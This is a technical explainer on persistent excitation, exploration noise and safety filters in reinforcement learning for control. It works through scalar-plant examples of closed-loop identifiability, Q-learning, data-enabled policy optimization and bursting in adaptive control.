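# Persistent excitation, exploration noise and safety filters in reinforcement learning for control

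## What are persistent excitation, exploration noise and safety filters?

Persistent excitation is a condition on the data a controller learns from. The system's signals must keep varying enough for the controller to learn how the system responds. Exploration noise is variation that a designer adds to the controller's actions to meet this condition. A safety filter is a component between the controller and the system. It lets safe actions through and changes or replaces those that could break a limit, such as a maximum speed or temperature.

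Karl Johan Åström and Torsten Bohlin introduced persistent excitation, the oldest of these ideas, in 1965, in work on estimating a system's dynamics from its recorded inputs and outputs. It became central to adaptive control, in which a controller is retuned while it runs, for instance because an aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions from the rewards that follow them, developed mainly in computer science. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference between the two fields to where they worked: reinforcement learning researchers could run millions of trials in simulators, often with no safety limits, while control engineers worked with physical machines and put stability first. Safety filters are one way to use learned controllers on physical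 machines.

### The feedback loop and what a controller can learn from it

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Its state x(t) is the set of numbers that describe it at time step t, such as the angle and speed of a joint. The input u(t), usually called the action in reinforcement learning, is whatever the controller can set, such as a torque. A policy is a rule that turns the state into an action. At each step the controller measures the state, computes an action and applies it, and the plant moves to a new state.

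A plant with one state and one input is enough to show most of the difficulties:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

Suppose the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, the learner knows neither, and x must stay between −1 and 1 to be safe. With no input, x grows by 20% at each step, so a deviation of 0.1 crosses the limit after 13 steps. With feedback u = −k x, the system becomes x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t), and x decays to zero for any gain k between 0.2 and 2.2.

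The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard way to choose k. The designer assigns each step a cost q x² + r u², where q weights deviation and r weights effort, and looks for the policy with the lowest total cost. With several states and inputs, matrices replace the two weights. For a linear plant, the best policy is linear, and the cost-to-go, which is the total future cost from a given state, is a quadratic function of that state. With q = r = 1, the scalar plant's best gain is about 0.79, and each step then reduces the deviation to 41% of its previous value.

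That calculation needs a and b. Certainty equivalence means estimating them and then designing the controller as if the estimates were true. The method is simple, but every estimation error carries over into the controller. A learner that estimated b correctly but estimated a as 0.3 would compute a gain of 0.15, which is too weak to stabilize the plant, and x would grow by about 5% per step.

*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents estimating a model in this way as one of three approaches. The other two are approximate dynamic programming, which estimates the cost-to-go (or its negative, the value function) from observed data, and policy search, which adjusts the policy directly. Policy search often uses a policy gradient, an estimate of how long-run reward would change with each of the policy's parameters.

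Actor-critic methods combine the last two. The actor is the learned policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of long-run reward. The version that Vernade and colleagues describe changes the actor's parameters in proportion to

(Q(x,u) − V(x)) ∇ log π(u|x)

Here π(u|x) is the probability that the policy gives to action u in state x, Q(x,u) is the critic's estimate of the reward that follows that action, and V(x) is the average of Q over the policy's own actions. An action becomes more likely when its Q(x,u) is above V(x). This comparison depends on the quality of the critic's training data. If those data include only one action in each state, they provide no evidence about the others.

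### Persistent excitation

For the scalar plant, the regressor φ(t) = (x(t), u(t)) contains the measured quantities and θ = (a, b) contains the unknowns, so x(t+1) = φ(t)ᵀθ. One step of data gives one equation in two unknowns. It determines the component of θ along φ(t) but not the perpendicular component, so the learner needs regressors that point in different directions.

The outer product φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ is the square matrix of all products of two entries of φ(t). The sum of these matrices over a window of N steps is the information matrix:

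M(t) = φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + … + φ(t+N−1)φ(t+N−1)ᵀ

The regressor is persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a level α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

M(t) ≥ α I

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality means that M(t) − αI has no negative eigenvalue. In *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) N has the name "persistency window" and α "lower bound". Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, add an upper bound, which keeps the signals from growing without limit.

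The condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of M(t) never to fall below α. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) uses an equivalent continuous-time form that makes this eigenvalue easier to picture. For a unit vector w in parameter space, the total of (φᵀw)² over the window measures how much information the data contain about θ along w. The smallest eigenvalue is the total for the direction with the least information. If it is zero, φᵀw was zero throughout the window for that direction, so θ and θ + w predict exactly the same measurements, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

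"Persistent" means that the requirement must hold on every window. Goel and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the regressor at step k is 1/√(k+1). The total information grows without limit, but the amount in successive windows of fixed length shrinks toward zero, so the signal is not persistently exciting. Ordinary least squares, which weighs all past data equally, would still converge to the parameter. Persistent excitation is sufficient for convergence, but it is not necessary when the plant never changes. A steady supply of information matters when the plant drifts or the estimator discounts old data.

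The number of parameters a learner can identify from an input signal depends on the signal's shape. Suppose a plant's output is a weighted sum of its last n inputs, with unknown weights, so that the regressor is (u(t), u(t−1), …, u(t−n+1)). If n = 1, a constant nonzero input c gives N c² of information about the weight over N samples, which is enough to identify it. If n = 2, the regressor is always (c, c) and the information matrix has eigenvalues 2N c² and 0, so the learner can estimate the sum of the weights but not their difference.

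A sinusoid sin(ωt) does better, because the pair (u(t), u(t−1)) traces an ellipse and so covers both directions. Averaged over a long window, the two eigenvalues per step are (1 + cos ω)/2 and (1 − cos ω)/2, both positive for ω between 0 and π. With three weights the sinusoid fails, since it satisfies

u(t) − 2 cos(ω) u(t−1) + u(t−2) = 0

at every step, and the direction (1, −2 cos ω, 1) receives no information at all. So a constant identifies one parameter and a sinusoid two, while white noise, a sequence of unrelated random values, can identify any number. These counts settle only whether the smallest eigenvalue is positive. At ω = 0.1 the weaker of the sinusoid's two directions gets about 400 times less information than the stronger, and with noisy sensors that could amount to very little.

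The UC Berkeley course slides *Parameter Convergence in Least Squares Estimation and Persistence of Excitation* (2016) include a simulated plant with four unknown parameters. The estimates converge to the true values under two sinusoids or random noise, but not under a step input or a single sinusoid. In *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) simulated a plant with six parameters and an input of two sinusoids, one fewer than needed. The parameter error levelled off above zero, and the growth of the information matrix's smallest eigenvalue also levelled off. Adding white noise to the same input brought the error to zero.

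A learner cannot detect such a failure from its prediction error. In the noise-free setting that Oveissi and Goel analyse, the one-step prediction error goes to zero whether or not the regressor is persistently exciting. The estimates then fit the data the plant produced but may be wrong for every other input.

In a feedback loop, the designer cannot choose the regressor freely because it contains the plant's state. A good controller holds that state near a set point. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is why a trajectory under good control may not contain enough information to identify the plant.

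### Exploration noise

The usual remedy is to add something to the action. Oveissi and Goel write the input as

u(t) = ū(t) + σ w(t)

where ū(t) is the nominal input, w(t) is white noise with variance one, and σ sets the amplitude. Control engineers often call the added term a probing signal. For a stable plant, a nominal input fixed in advance and a constant σ, the expected information matrix over N steps is at least N σ² λ times the identity. The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product that the noise alone would generate at unit amplitude. Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the guaranteed information. The price is worse tracking and more control effort for as long as the noise lasts.

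Those assumptions do not apply unchanged to plants like the scalar plant, which is unstable without feedback and whose nominal input, under feedback, depends on past noise. White noise still helps, but the guarantee needs a different proof.

In reinforcement learning, the noise is often part of the policy. The actor in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, outputs a mean and a spread for each action, draws a random value from that distribution and squashes it into the permitted range. The algorithm also rewards randomness to keep the spread from collapsing too early. Vernade and colleagues connect this practice to persistent excitation and say that designing exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning at once is an open problem.

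### Safety filters

With a filter in the loop there are two actions to keep apart. The proposed action is the policy's output, noise included. The executed action is the one that reaches the plant. In its basic form the filter picks, from all the actions that are safe in the current state, the one closest to the proposal:

executed action = the safe u that minimises ‖u − proposed action‖²

If the proposed action is already safe, the filter passes it unchanged. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, call the set of states where this happens the filter-inactive set. Their general definition of a safety filter requires the filtered system to stay within its limits for all future time, not just at the next step, whenever it starts from a state in a specified set.

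A filter looks so far ahead because an action can break no limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator could deliver at most 0.1 in either direction. The state x = 0.6 is well within the limit of 1, but even the strongest correction gives 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, and x keeps rising whatever the controller does. A sound filter would therefore have to keep x within ±0.5.

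One common design uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, state the discrete-time condition as

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(t)), with 0 < η ≤ 1

If h is non-negative now, it stays non-negative at the next step, and a smaller η makes the state approach the boundary more slowly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses continuous time, where the corresponding condition is a linear inequality in the input. Finding the closest safe action is then a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly at every step. Finding a valid h is the hard part, especially when the actuators are weak.

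A predictive filter replaces the barrier function with a plan. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter searches at each step for a sequence of inputs that respects the limits and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. If it finds one, it applies the first input and keeps the rest as a backup. If it finds none, it follows the plan from an earlier step. When the model is uncertain, the filter tightens the limits inside the plan to leave room for prediction error.

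The third design switches to a backup controller, a fixed controller that the designer trusts. In model predictive shielding, as Kim and colleagues restate it, the filter simulates the proposed policy for one control interval and the backup controller after that. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends where the backup controller can hold the plant, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, and its action can be far from the proposed one. The test can also be stricter than necessary, because it can reject an action when the backup controller could not keep the plant safe from the new state, even if the proposed policy could have.

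These designs can execute very different actions on the scalar plant. Suppose x = 0.8, the actuator is strong enough for any action required, and each filter uses the true values of a and b. The LQR action is −0.63, and exploration noise of +0.7 changes the proposed action to 0.07, which would move x to 1.03, past the limit of 1. A barrier filter with h = 1 − x for the upper limit, h = 1 + x for the lower and η = 0.5 lets x cover at most half the remaining distance to either limit in one step, so it executes −0.06. A predictive filter can let x reach the limit if it has a plan to bring x back, so it executes 0.04. A filter that switches to a backup controller that returns x to zero in one step executes −0.96, and would execute the same action for any other proposal it rejected in that state.

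The learner needs the plant to receive varied inputs, including some its current policy would not choose. The safety filter changes or discards some of these inputs near a limit, and the learner may learn less about the plant from their replacements.

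## Why can a controller not learn from its own undisturbed feedback?

Without exploration noise, a feedback controller's input is a fixed function of the state. Each state always comes with the same input, so a learner cannot separate their effects using the data. This problem affects both model-free and model-based learners.

### The line of indistinguishable models

Run the scalar plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), under u = −0.7x. Then

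x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t)

and the learner sees x halve at every step. A model with estimates â and b̂ predicts x(t+1) = (â − 0.7b̂)x(t), so it fits the data perfectly whenever

â − 0.7b̂ = 0.5

This equation describes a line in the plane of possible models. The regressor is always a multiple of (1, −0.7), so moving the estimates along the line, in the direction (0.7, 1), doesn't change the predictions. Starting from another state or running the system for longer gives the same equation.

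The models on the line give the same predictions under u = −0.7x but different predictions under any other gain. The table shows the results of designing an LQR controller for each of four of these models, with both cost weights equal to one, and applying it to the real plant.

| Estimates (â, b̂) | Predicted x(t+1) under u = −0.7x | LQR gain for this model | Real plant under that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
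| (1.2, 1), the true values | 0.5x(t) | 0.79 | x falls to 41% at each step |
| (1.9, 2) | 0.5x(t) | 0.83 | x falls to 37% at each step |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5x(t) | 0 | x grows by 20% at each step |
| (−0.2, −1) | 0.5x(t) | 0.10 | x grows by 10% at each step |

Certainty equivalence can therefore produce either a nearly optimal controller or one that destabilises the plant, even though the model fits the data perfectly in both cases. The present gain of 0.7 stabilises every plant on the line, but the data are not sufficient to improve it. No other gain stabilises them all, because under a gain k the model predicts x(t+1) = (0.5 + (0.7 − k)b̂)x(t), which grows for some values of b̂.

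A linear plant with n states and m inputs follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Under the feedback u = −Kx, the controller can learn only the matrix A − BK. Replacing A with A + DK and B with B + D gives the same closed loop for any n × m matrix D, so the plants it cannot tell apart form a set with nm dimensions, which is a line when n = m = 1.

Outside knowledge can shrink this set. For example, if the designer already knows that b = 1, the scalar data give a = 1.2. The set grows when more quantities are unknown. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) considers a plant whose unknown gain and time constant can both be identified from an open-loop experiment. In closed loop, if the controller's gain is also unknown, the data still determine the time constant but cannot separate the plant's gain from the controller's.

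### Data from a second gain

Now run the plant for a while under u = −0.2x. The state stays where it is, since 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and the models that fit satisfy

â − 0.2b̂ = 1

Subtracting the earlier equation leaves 0.5b̂ = 0.5, so b̂ = 1 and â = 1.2. These are the true plant's parameters, and the only values that satisfy both equations.

With imperfect data, the accuracy of this method depends on how far apart the two gains are. The estimate of b is the difference between the two observed ratios x(t+1)/x(t), divided by the difference between the gains. If each ratio is off by up to 0.01, the error in b̂ is at most 0.04 with gains of 0.7 and 0.2, but can reach 0.2 with gains of 0.7 and 0.6. However, a gain of 0.2 is riskier to run than 0.6 because it puts this system exactly on the edge of instability.

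A change of set point has a similar effect. Under u = −0.7x + c, where c is a constant, a plant that starts at zero moves to x = 2c and stays there with u = −0.4c. The ratio of input to state changes on the way, which is enough to identify both coefficients. Once the plant has settled, u equals −0.2x at every step, so the data again repeat a single equation.

For a general linear plant with n states and m inputs, the test is whether the matrix whose rows are the recorded inputs and states has rank n + m. *Low-complexity Learning of Linear Quadratic Regulators from Noisy Data* (2020) explains that noise-free data with this rank contain all the information about the dynamics, and compares the requirement to active exploration in reinforcement learning. Under u = −0.7x, the input row is a multiple of the state row, so the matrix has rank 1, but the scalar plant needs rank 2.

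Jan Willems and colleagues proved in 2005 that an experimenter can guarantee this rank through the choice of input alone. Their result, Willems' fundamental lemma, relies on persistent excitation, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines for a finite record. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order L if the matrix whose rows are L successively shifted copies of the sequence has full row rank. If the plant is controllable (the input can steer the state anywhere), an input that is persistently exciting of order n + 1 gives the data rank n + m. The scalar plant needs order 2, so the matrix has two rows. Under undisturbed feedback the input halves at each step along with the state, which makes the second row half the first, and the condition fails.

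The same review reports that the lemma has led researchers to ask whether data-driven control needs persistent excitation. On the scalar plant, data without it were enough to confirm that a gain of 0.7 stabilises the plant, but not to find the best gain. Kang and You (2026), in *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization*, likewise treat full rank as necessary for designing an LQR controller.

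### Learning a critic instead of a model

A model-free learner skips a and b and estimates the action-value function Q(x,u). In LQR this is the total cost of applying u now and following the current policy afterwards, so lower is better. Under u = −0.7x the cost-to-go from state x is about 1.99x², and therefore

Q(x,u) = x² + u² + 1.99(1.2x + u)² ≈ 3.86x² + 4.77xu + 2.99u²

For a given x, the action with the lowest Q is u = −0.80x. One round of evaluating the policy and then taking the best action moves the gain from 0.70 to 0.80, close to the optimum of 0.79.

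The learner has to find the three coefficients from data. Write them as h = (h₁, h₂, h₃) and the features as z(x,u) = (x², xu, u²). When u = −0.7x, the features become x² times (1, −0.7, 0.49), and the data fix only one combination:

h₁ − 0.7h₂ + 0.49h₃ = 1.99

The functions that fit the critic's data form a plane, rather than the line of models that fit in the model learner's case. One of these functions is h = (1.50, 0, 1), and the best action under it is u = 0, which lets the plant diverge.

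Bradtke, Ydstie and Barto (1994), in *Adaptive linear quadratic control using policy iteration*, proved that a learner of this kind converges to the optimal controller if the plant is controllable and a certain signal vector is persistently exciting. They presented it as the first such convergence result for a continuous problem. The method rests on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next. For the scalar plant under a policy with gain k, it is

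h·z(x(t), u(t)) = x(t)² + u(t)² + h·z(x(t+1), −k x(t+1))

The action on the left is the one the plant received, exploration noise included. On the right is the action the policy would take next without noise. Collecting the terms in h gives one linear equation per step:

h·[z(x(t), u(t)) − z(x(t+1), −k x(t+1))] = x(t)² + u(t)²

The bracketed vectors form the rows of a matrix Φ, and the costs form a vector c. The least-squares solution h = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀc exists only if Φ has full column rank, which here is 3. Undisturbed feedback gives rank 1. A second gain, which was enough to identify the model, raises the rank to 2, and the learner needs a third gain to reach 3. For n states and m inputs, the required rank is (n+m)(n+m+1)/2.

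Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* gives the full procedure, which starts with a controller that already stabilises the plant. It applies that controller plus noise for N steps while least squares updates h, then switches to the gain that minimises the estimated Q, and repeats. Bradtke tested it with N = 500 on a simulated flexible beam with 20 states and one input, which has 231 coefficients to estimate. After eight improvements, only numerical precision limited further progress.

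Bradtke's plant was deterministic, and he wrote that he did not know how to characterise an exploration signal that met the theorem's excitation condition. He used normally distributed noise, which did not meet the condition but worked well anyway.

Excitation was also not enough for a variant that tries to learn the optimal Q directly, without evaluating one policy at a time. On the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with future costs discounted by 0.9 per step, Bradtke found two solutions to the equation this variant solves. One is the optimal function. The other implies u = 1.7x, which multiplies the state by 2.7 at every step. The algorithm converged to whichever solution was closer to its initial guess.

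Jiang and Jiang (2012), in *Computational adaptive optimal control for continuous-time linear systems with completely unknown dynamics*, developed a continuous-time policy iteration that also works from recorded states and inputs. Zhang and Li (2022), in *Data-driven policy iteration algorithm for continuous-time stochastic linear-quadratic optimal control problems*, extend the approach to noisy plants and write out the equation. With the noise terms removed, and for one state and one input, it becomes

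p[x(t+δ)² − x(t)²] − 2rk′ ∫(u + kx)x ds = −∫(q + rk²)x² ds

The integrals run from t to t+δ, k is the current gain, and q and r are the known cost weights. The unknowns are p, which gives the current policy's cost-to-go px², and k′, the improved gain. If the plant runs only on its own feedback, u = −kx, then u + kx is zero throughout and k′ drops out of the equation. The learner can still solve for p and so evaluate its current policy, but it has no equation for k′ and cannot improve that policy.

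In the general case, Zhang and Li prove that the equations have a unique solution if the integrals of all state-state and state-input products over the recorded intervals have rank n(n+1)/2 + mn. None of these integrals involves k, so one sufficiently varied record can serve every round of improvement. *Optimal Output Feedback Learning Control for Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2025) notes that designers usually meet such rank conditions by adding exploration noise during data collection. *Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (2026) still adds this noise for plants that jump between several operating modes.

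Learning a controller without a model thus requires more varied data than identifying the model does. For a plant with the beam's dimensions, identifying A and B takes 21 independent regressors, since each step supplies 20 equations, one per state. The Jiang and Jiang condition requires rank 230, and Bradtke's requires rank 231. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) makes the same comparison for Q-learning and offers a method that solves the LQR problem under the weaker condition needed for identification.

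### Why a policy gradient needs deviations

Policy-gradient methods also have this problem. The actor's update uses the advantage, Q(x,u) − V(x). A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so the advantage of every action in its data is zero. Improving the policy requires the slope of Q with respect to the action, which the value of Q at a single action does not determine.

On the scalar plant at x = 1, the policy's action is −0.7. Applying −0.7 + e for one step, and the policy afterwards, changes the total cost by

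2.99e² + 0.59e

With e = 0 there is no second action to compare. The cost rises by 0.089 with e = 0.1 and falls by 0.029 with e = −0.1, so the slope is (0.089 + 0.029)/0.2 = 0.59. Because the slope is positive, the action should be more negative and the gain higher. A critic trained without deviations still gives a slope, but an arbitrary one. For example, h = (1.50, 0, 1) fits all the undisturbed data but has a slope of −1.4 at the same point, which would lower the gain.

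A random policy produces the deviations itself. *On the Analysis of Model-free Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2020) uses one for this reason, since it lets the designer apply the policy gradient method. If the policy adds normally distributed noise e with standard deviation σ, the actor's update multiplies the advantage by e/σ², and the average of that product is exactly the slope of 0.59. The average relies on deviations in both directions, so a safety filter that blocks one side can bias it. Using very small noise to approximate a noise-free policy works poorly, because an error of size η in the critic adds an error of about η/σ to each sample of the gradient.

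Some methods apply the two-gain remedy to cost, varying the gain instead of the individual actions. From x = 1, the total cost is 1.99 with a gain of 0.7 and 1.95 with a gain of 0.8, which again indicates that the gain should rise. This approach needs no critic, but *Linear Convergence of Data-Enabled Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Tracking* (Kang, Zhao and You, 2024) points out that it takes many complete trajectories, which makes it unsuitable for a controller that learns while it runs.

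### Data-enabled policy optimization

Data-enabled policy optimization, or DeePO, computes the gradient from one batch of data without running each candidate policy. *Data-enabled Policy Optimization for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2023) introduced it to narrow the gap in data requirements between policy optimization and model-based methods, which need far less data even on LQR problems.

The underlying idea comes from *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019), which expresses the closed loop under any linear controller as a combination of recorded data. Suppose the scalar plant has run for one step from x = 1 under each of the gains 0.7 and 0.2, and reached 0.5 and 1. A gain of 0.5 is 60% of the first gain plus 40% of the second. Because the plant is linear, the same mixture of outcomes predicts where that gain would lead:

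0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

This is correct because 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, even though the plant never ran with a gain of 0.5 and the calculation never used a or b.

In this form there is one weight for every recorded step, so the problem grows as data arrive. DeePO replaces the individual steps with averages. Let Λ be the information matrix of the vector (u, x) divided by the number of steps. For a gain k, the method solves

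Λv = (−k, 1)

for a vector v whose size does not depend on the length of the record. Multiplying v by the average of x(t+1)·(u(t), x(t)) predicts the closed loop. The cost is then an explicit function of v and the data, and the algorithm follows its gradient downhill.

DeePO does not compute a model explicitly, but it needs the same information as methods that do, so it also fails on data from undisturbed feedback. Under u = −0.7x, Λ is singular, and the equation has a solution only for k = 0.7, the gain already in use. Kang and colleagues prove that each DeePO step equals an ordinary gradient step on the least-squares model, multiplied by a matrix M that depends only on the data. Persistent excitation makes M positive definite, and the algorithm then converges at a geometric rate to the best controller for that model. On the undisturbed data, M is zero, so the gain would never change.

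Later work has extended the method without removing this requirement. *A Data-Enabled Primal-Dual Approach for Policy Learning* (2026) adds constraints and includes safe exploration among its numerical examples. Kang and You apply DeePO to tracking, where the plant follows a moving reference. Their controller updates its policy at every step of a single run. The control input is the sum of a feedback term, a term that anticipates the reference, and exploration noise. They call the noise "strictly necessary".

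Their convergence theorem assumes that the initial policy stabilises the plant, that the smallest singular value of Λ stays above a positive level γ² throughout, and that the average size of the process noise (random disturbances acting on the plant) is at most δ². If γ/δ is large enough, the gap to the optimal cost shrinks geometrically until it reaches a level inversely proportional to γ/δ.

Kang and You assume the excitation level in their theorem rather than deriving it from the noise they add. In simulation, normally distributed noise kept the excitation roughly constant, as the theorem requires. The learner's own feedback makes successive data points depend on one another, and Kang and You leave a proof for that case to future work. Their online test averaged ten runs on one randomly generated plant with four states and four inputs. That plant was stable without control, so the test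 is weak evidence about plants like the scalar one, which need feedback during learning.

### What process noise can replace

Real plants are never free of disturbances, and it might seem that gusts, friction and load changes would supply the missing variation. Add process noise w(t) to the scalar plant, and exploration noise e(t) to its input:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −0.7x(t) + e(t)

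The direction along which the models were indistinguishable was (0.7, 1). The regressor's component in that direction is proportional to

0.7x(t) + u(t) = 0.7x(t) − 0.7x(t) + e(t) = e(t)

The state cancels, and the process noise w cancels with it. If e is zero, no amount of process noise lets the learner distinguish between the models on the line a − 0.7b = 0.5. The noise can only make the estimate of the line's position more precise, because it keeps x from decaying to zero and so keeps providing data about a − 0.7b.

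Process noise can, however, excite parts of the plant that the input does not reach. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) shows that even a rich input cannot identify the whole plant if some mode (an independent pattern of motion) is absent from the initial state and unaffected by the input. For example, a second state that follows x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t) and starts at zero will stay at zero whatever u is, so the 0.9 cannot be estimated until a disturbance moves x₂.

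Process noise can replace exploration noise when the controller has memory. Suppose the feedback uses the previous measurement, u(t) = −0.5x(t−1). The plant is still stable, but the input is no longer a multiple of the current state. Process noise keeps successive states from being exact multiples of each other, so the regressor continues to cover both directions and the learner can identify a and b without a probing signal.

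*Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) relies on this effect to estimate how electrical loads respond to small disturbances. It states that identification is impossible if the feedback is a constant matrix and no external signal enters the loop, and that accurate results require feedback with sufficiently complex dynamics of its own. The loads in that study had such feedback, but a controller that multiplies the current state by a fixed gain, such as the standard LQR controller, has no dynamics of its own.

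## What goes wrong when excitation fades but the updates go on?

If a learner keeps redesigning the controller from uninformative data, its estimates can move to values that fit all the recorded data but fail as soon as the gain changes. Such data do no harm if the controller stays fixed.

### An update that destabilises the plant

Take the scalar plant under u = −0.7x again, and suppose the learner's estimates are (0.15, −0.5). They lie on the line of models that fit, since 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the prediction error is zero. This time the designer wants to bring the state to zero in one step, which control engineers call deadbeat control. The model requires â − b̂k = 0, so

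k = 0.15 / (−0.5) = −0.3

The real plant then follows x(t+1) = (1.2 + 0.3)x(t) = 1.5x(t), so the state, which had been halving at every step, now grows by 50% at every step.

The loop can fail even when b̂ has the right sign. For any model on the line, the deadbeat gain is 0.7 + 0.5/b̂, and it multiplies the real state by 0.5(1 − 1/b̂) at each step. The loop fails to settle for every b̂ from −1 to 1/3. With b̂ = 0.2, for example, the gain is 3.2 and the state doubles and changes sign at each step. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists this among the field's known difficulties: an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that an adaptive algorithm suggests may introduce instability.

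What happens next depends on the estimator. Without noise, least squares that keeps the old data recovers after one step, because the new gain adds the equation â + 0.3b̂ = 1.5, and only the true values satisfy both this equation and the old one. Many adaptive controllers use a rule that needs less computation and stores no data. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes one such rule, the projection algorithm, which in its simplest form makes the smallest change to the estimates that fits the latest measurement. The table shows this rule running from x = 0.01, with a new deadbeat gain at every step.

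| Estimates (â, b̂) | Gain | Factor on the real plant | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, −0.50) | −0.30 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| (1.53, −0.09) | −17.5 | 18.7 | 0.28 |
| (1.59, 0.98) | 1.62 | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| (1.47, 1.17) | 1.26 | −0.06 | 0.007 |

The first correction makes things much worse because it moves b̂ close to zero, which leads to a large input. That input reveals the true sign of b, and two steps later the plant is under control again. In between, the state grows 28-fold, so from x = 0.1 it would reach 2.8, past the safety limit of 1.

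The estimates end near (1.44, 1.20), while the true values are (1.2, 1). Their ratio is correct, so the gain is correct too. The state therefore goes to zero, and learning stops.

### The burst cycle

The example began with bad estimates, but a controller can also start with good ones and lose them. Engineers call the result bursting, in which short, violent errors interrupt long quiet periods. Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, showed that several widely used algorithms behave this way and recommended inputs with rich spectra as the remedy.

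España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, worked out the cycle for a plant simple enough to follow by hand. Their plant is the scalar plant with b = 1 known, a unknown and a constant disturbance d, such as a misaligned actuator might cause:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d, with u(t) = −k(t)x(t)

The controller adjusts its gain directly:

k(t+1) = k(t) + x(t)x(t+1)/(1 + x(t)²)

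If the state keeps its sign from one step to the next, the feedback looks too weak and the rule raises the gain. If the state changes sign, the rule lowers the gain. The rule is sensible when there is no disturbance. Any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 stabilises the plant.

With d = 0.05 and a starting gain of 1.2, the ideal value, the state rests at d/(k − 0.2), which is initially 0.05, instead of going to zero. The state has the same sign at every step, so each update raises the gain by about x², initially 0.0025. During this drift stage, the gain reaches 2.2 after roughly 930 steps, while the resting error falls from 0.05 to 0.025. The controller therefore appears to improve until it loses stability.

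When the gain k is above 2.2, any small deviation in the state x changes sign and grows at each step. As x grows large, d has little effect, and one update divides the gain's error, k − 1.2, by 1 + x². That removes 0.25% of the error at x = 0.05 but 90% at x = 3. The gain then falls back into the stabilising range, the state shrinks, excitation fades and the drift begins again.

España and Praly found that the eruption and recovery are short, while the drift, whose speed is of order d², can be very long. Halving the disturbance to 0.025 lengthens the drift in this example to about 3,700 steps. A smaller disturbance therefore makes the fault harder to find in testing but does not remove it.

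### Bursts despite persistent excitation

Anderson attributed bursting to a lack of persistent excitation, but España and Praly showed that this is not the only cause. Suppose the controller has to hold the state at a constant target r, with u = −kx + r. Bursts can still occur, even though there is only one unknown and a constant nonzero signal is persistently exciting for one unknown.

The adaptation settles only when x equals r. With a disturbance d, the feedback must cancel d exactly for this to happen, which requires k = 1.2 + d/r. Deviations from the target are then multiplied by −d/r at each step. With r = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the factor is −0.5 and the loop is stable. With r = 0.04 and the same d, the factor is −1.25, so the only gain that meets the target makes the loop unstable.

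For small disturbances, the outcome depends on the ratio of the target r to the disturbance d. If the target is larger than the disturbance, the signals remain bounded and no bursts occur. If it is smaller but has the same sign, España and Praly expect any bursts to die out into a steady oscillation that repeats every two steps. If the signs are opposite or the target is zero, bursts can continue indefinitely and some trajectories grow without limit. They prove the local stability results but acknowledge that parts of this classification rest on simulation and conjecture. A regulator normally works with both r and d close to zero, where a small change in either can move it from one of these behaviours to another.

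The amount of excitation therefore has to be judged against the disturbance. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a general theorem from 1986 that the signals of a standard adaptive controller stay bounded if the excitation exceeds a certain multiple of the largest disturbance. Below that level, for some plants and disturbances, some reference signals make the gain drift without limit.

The frequency of the excitation also matters. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved that when a model leaves out some fast dynamics, such as an actuator's lag, parameters can drift even with persistently exciting signals and arbitrarily slow updates. The update accumulates the product of an error and a signal. A lag of more than a quarter of a cycle reverses the average sign of that product, so the estimate moves away from the correct value.

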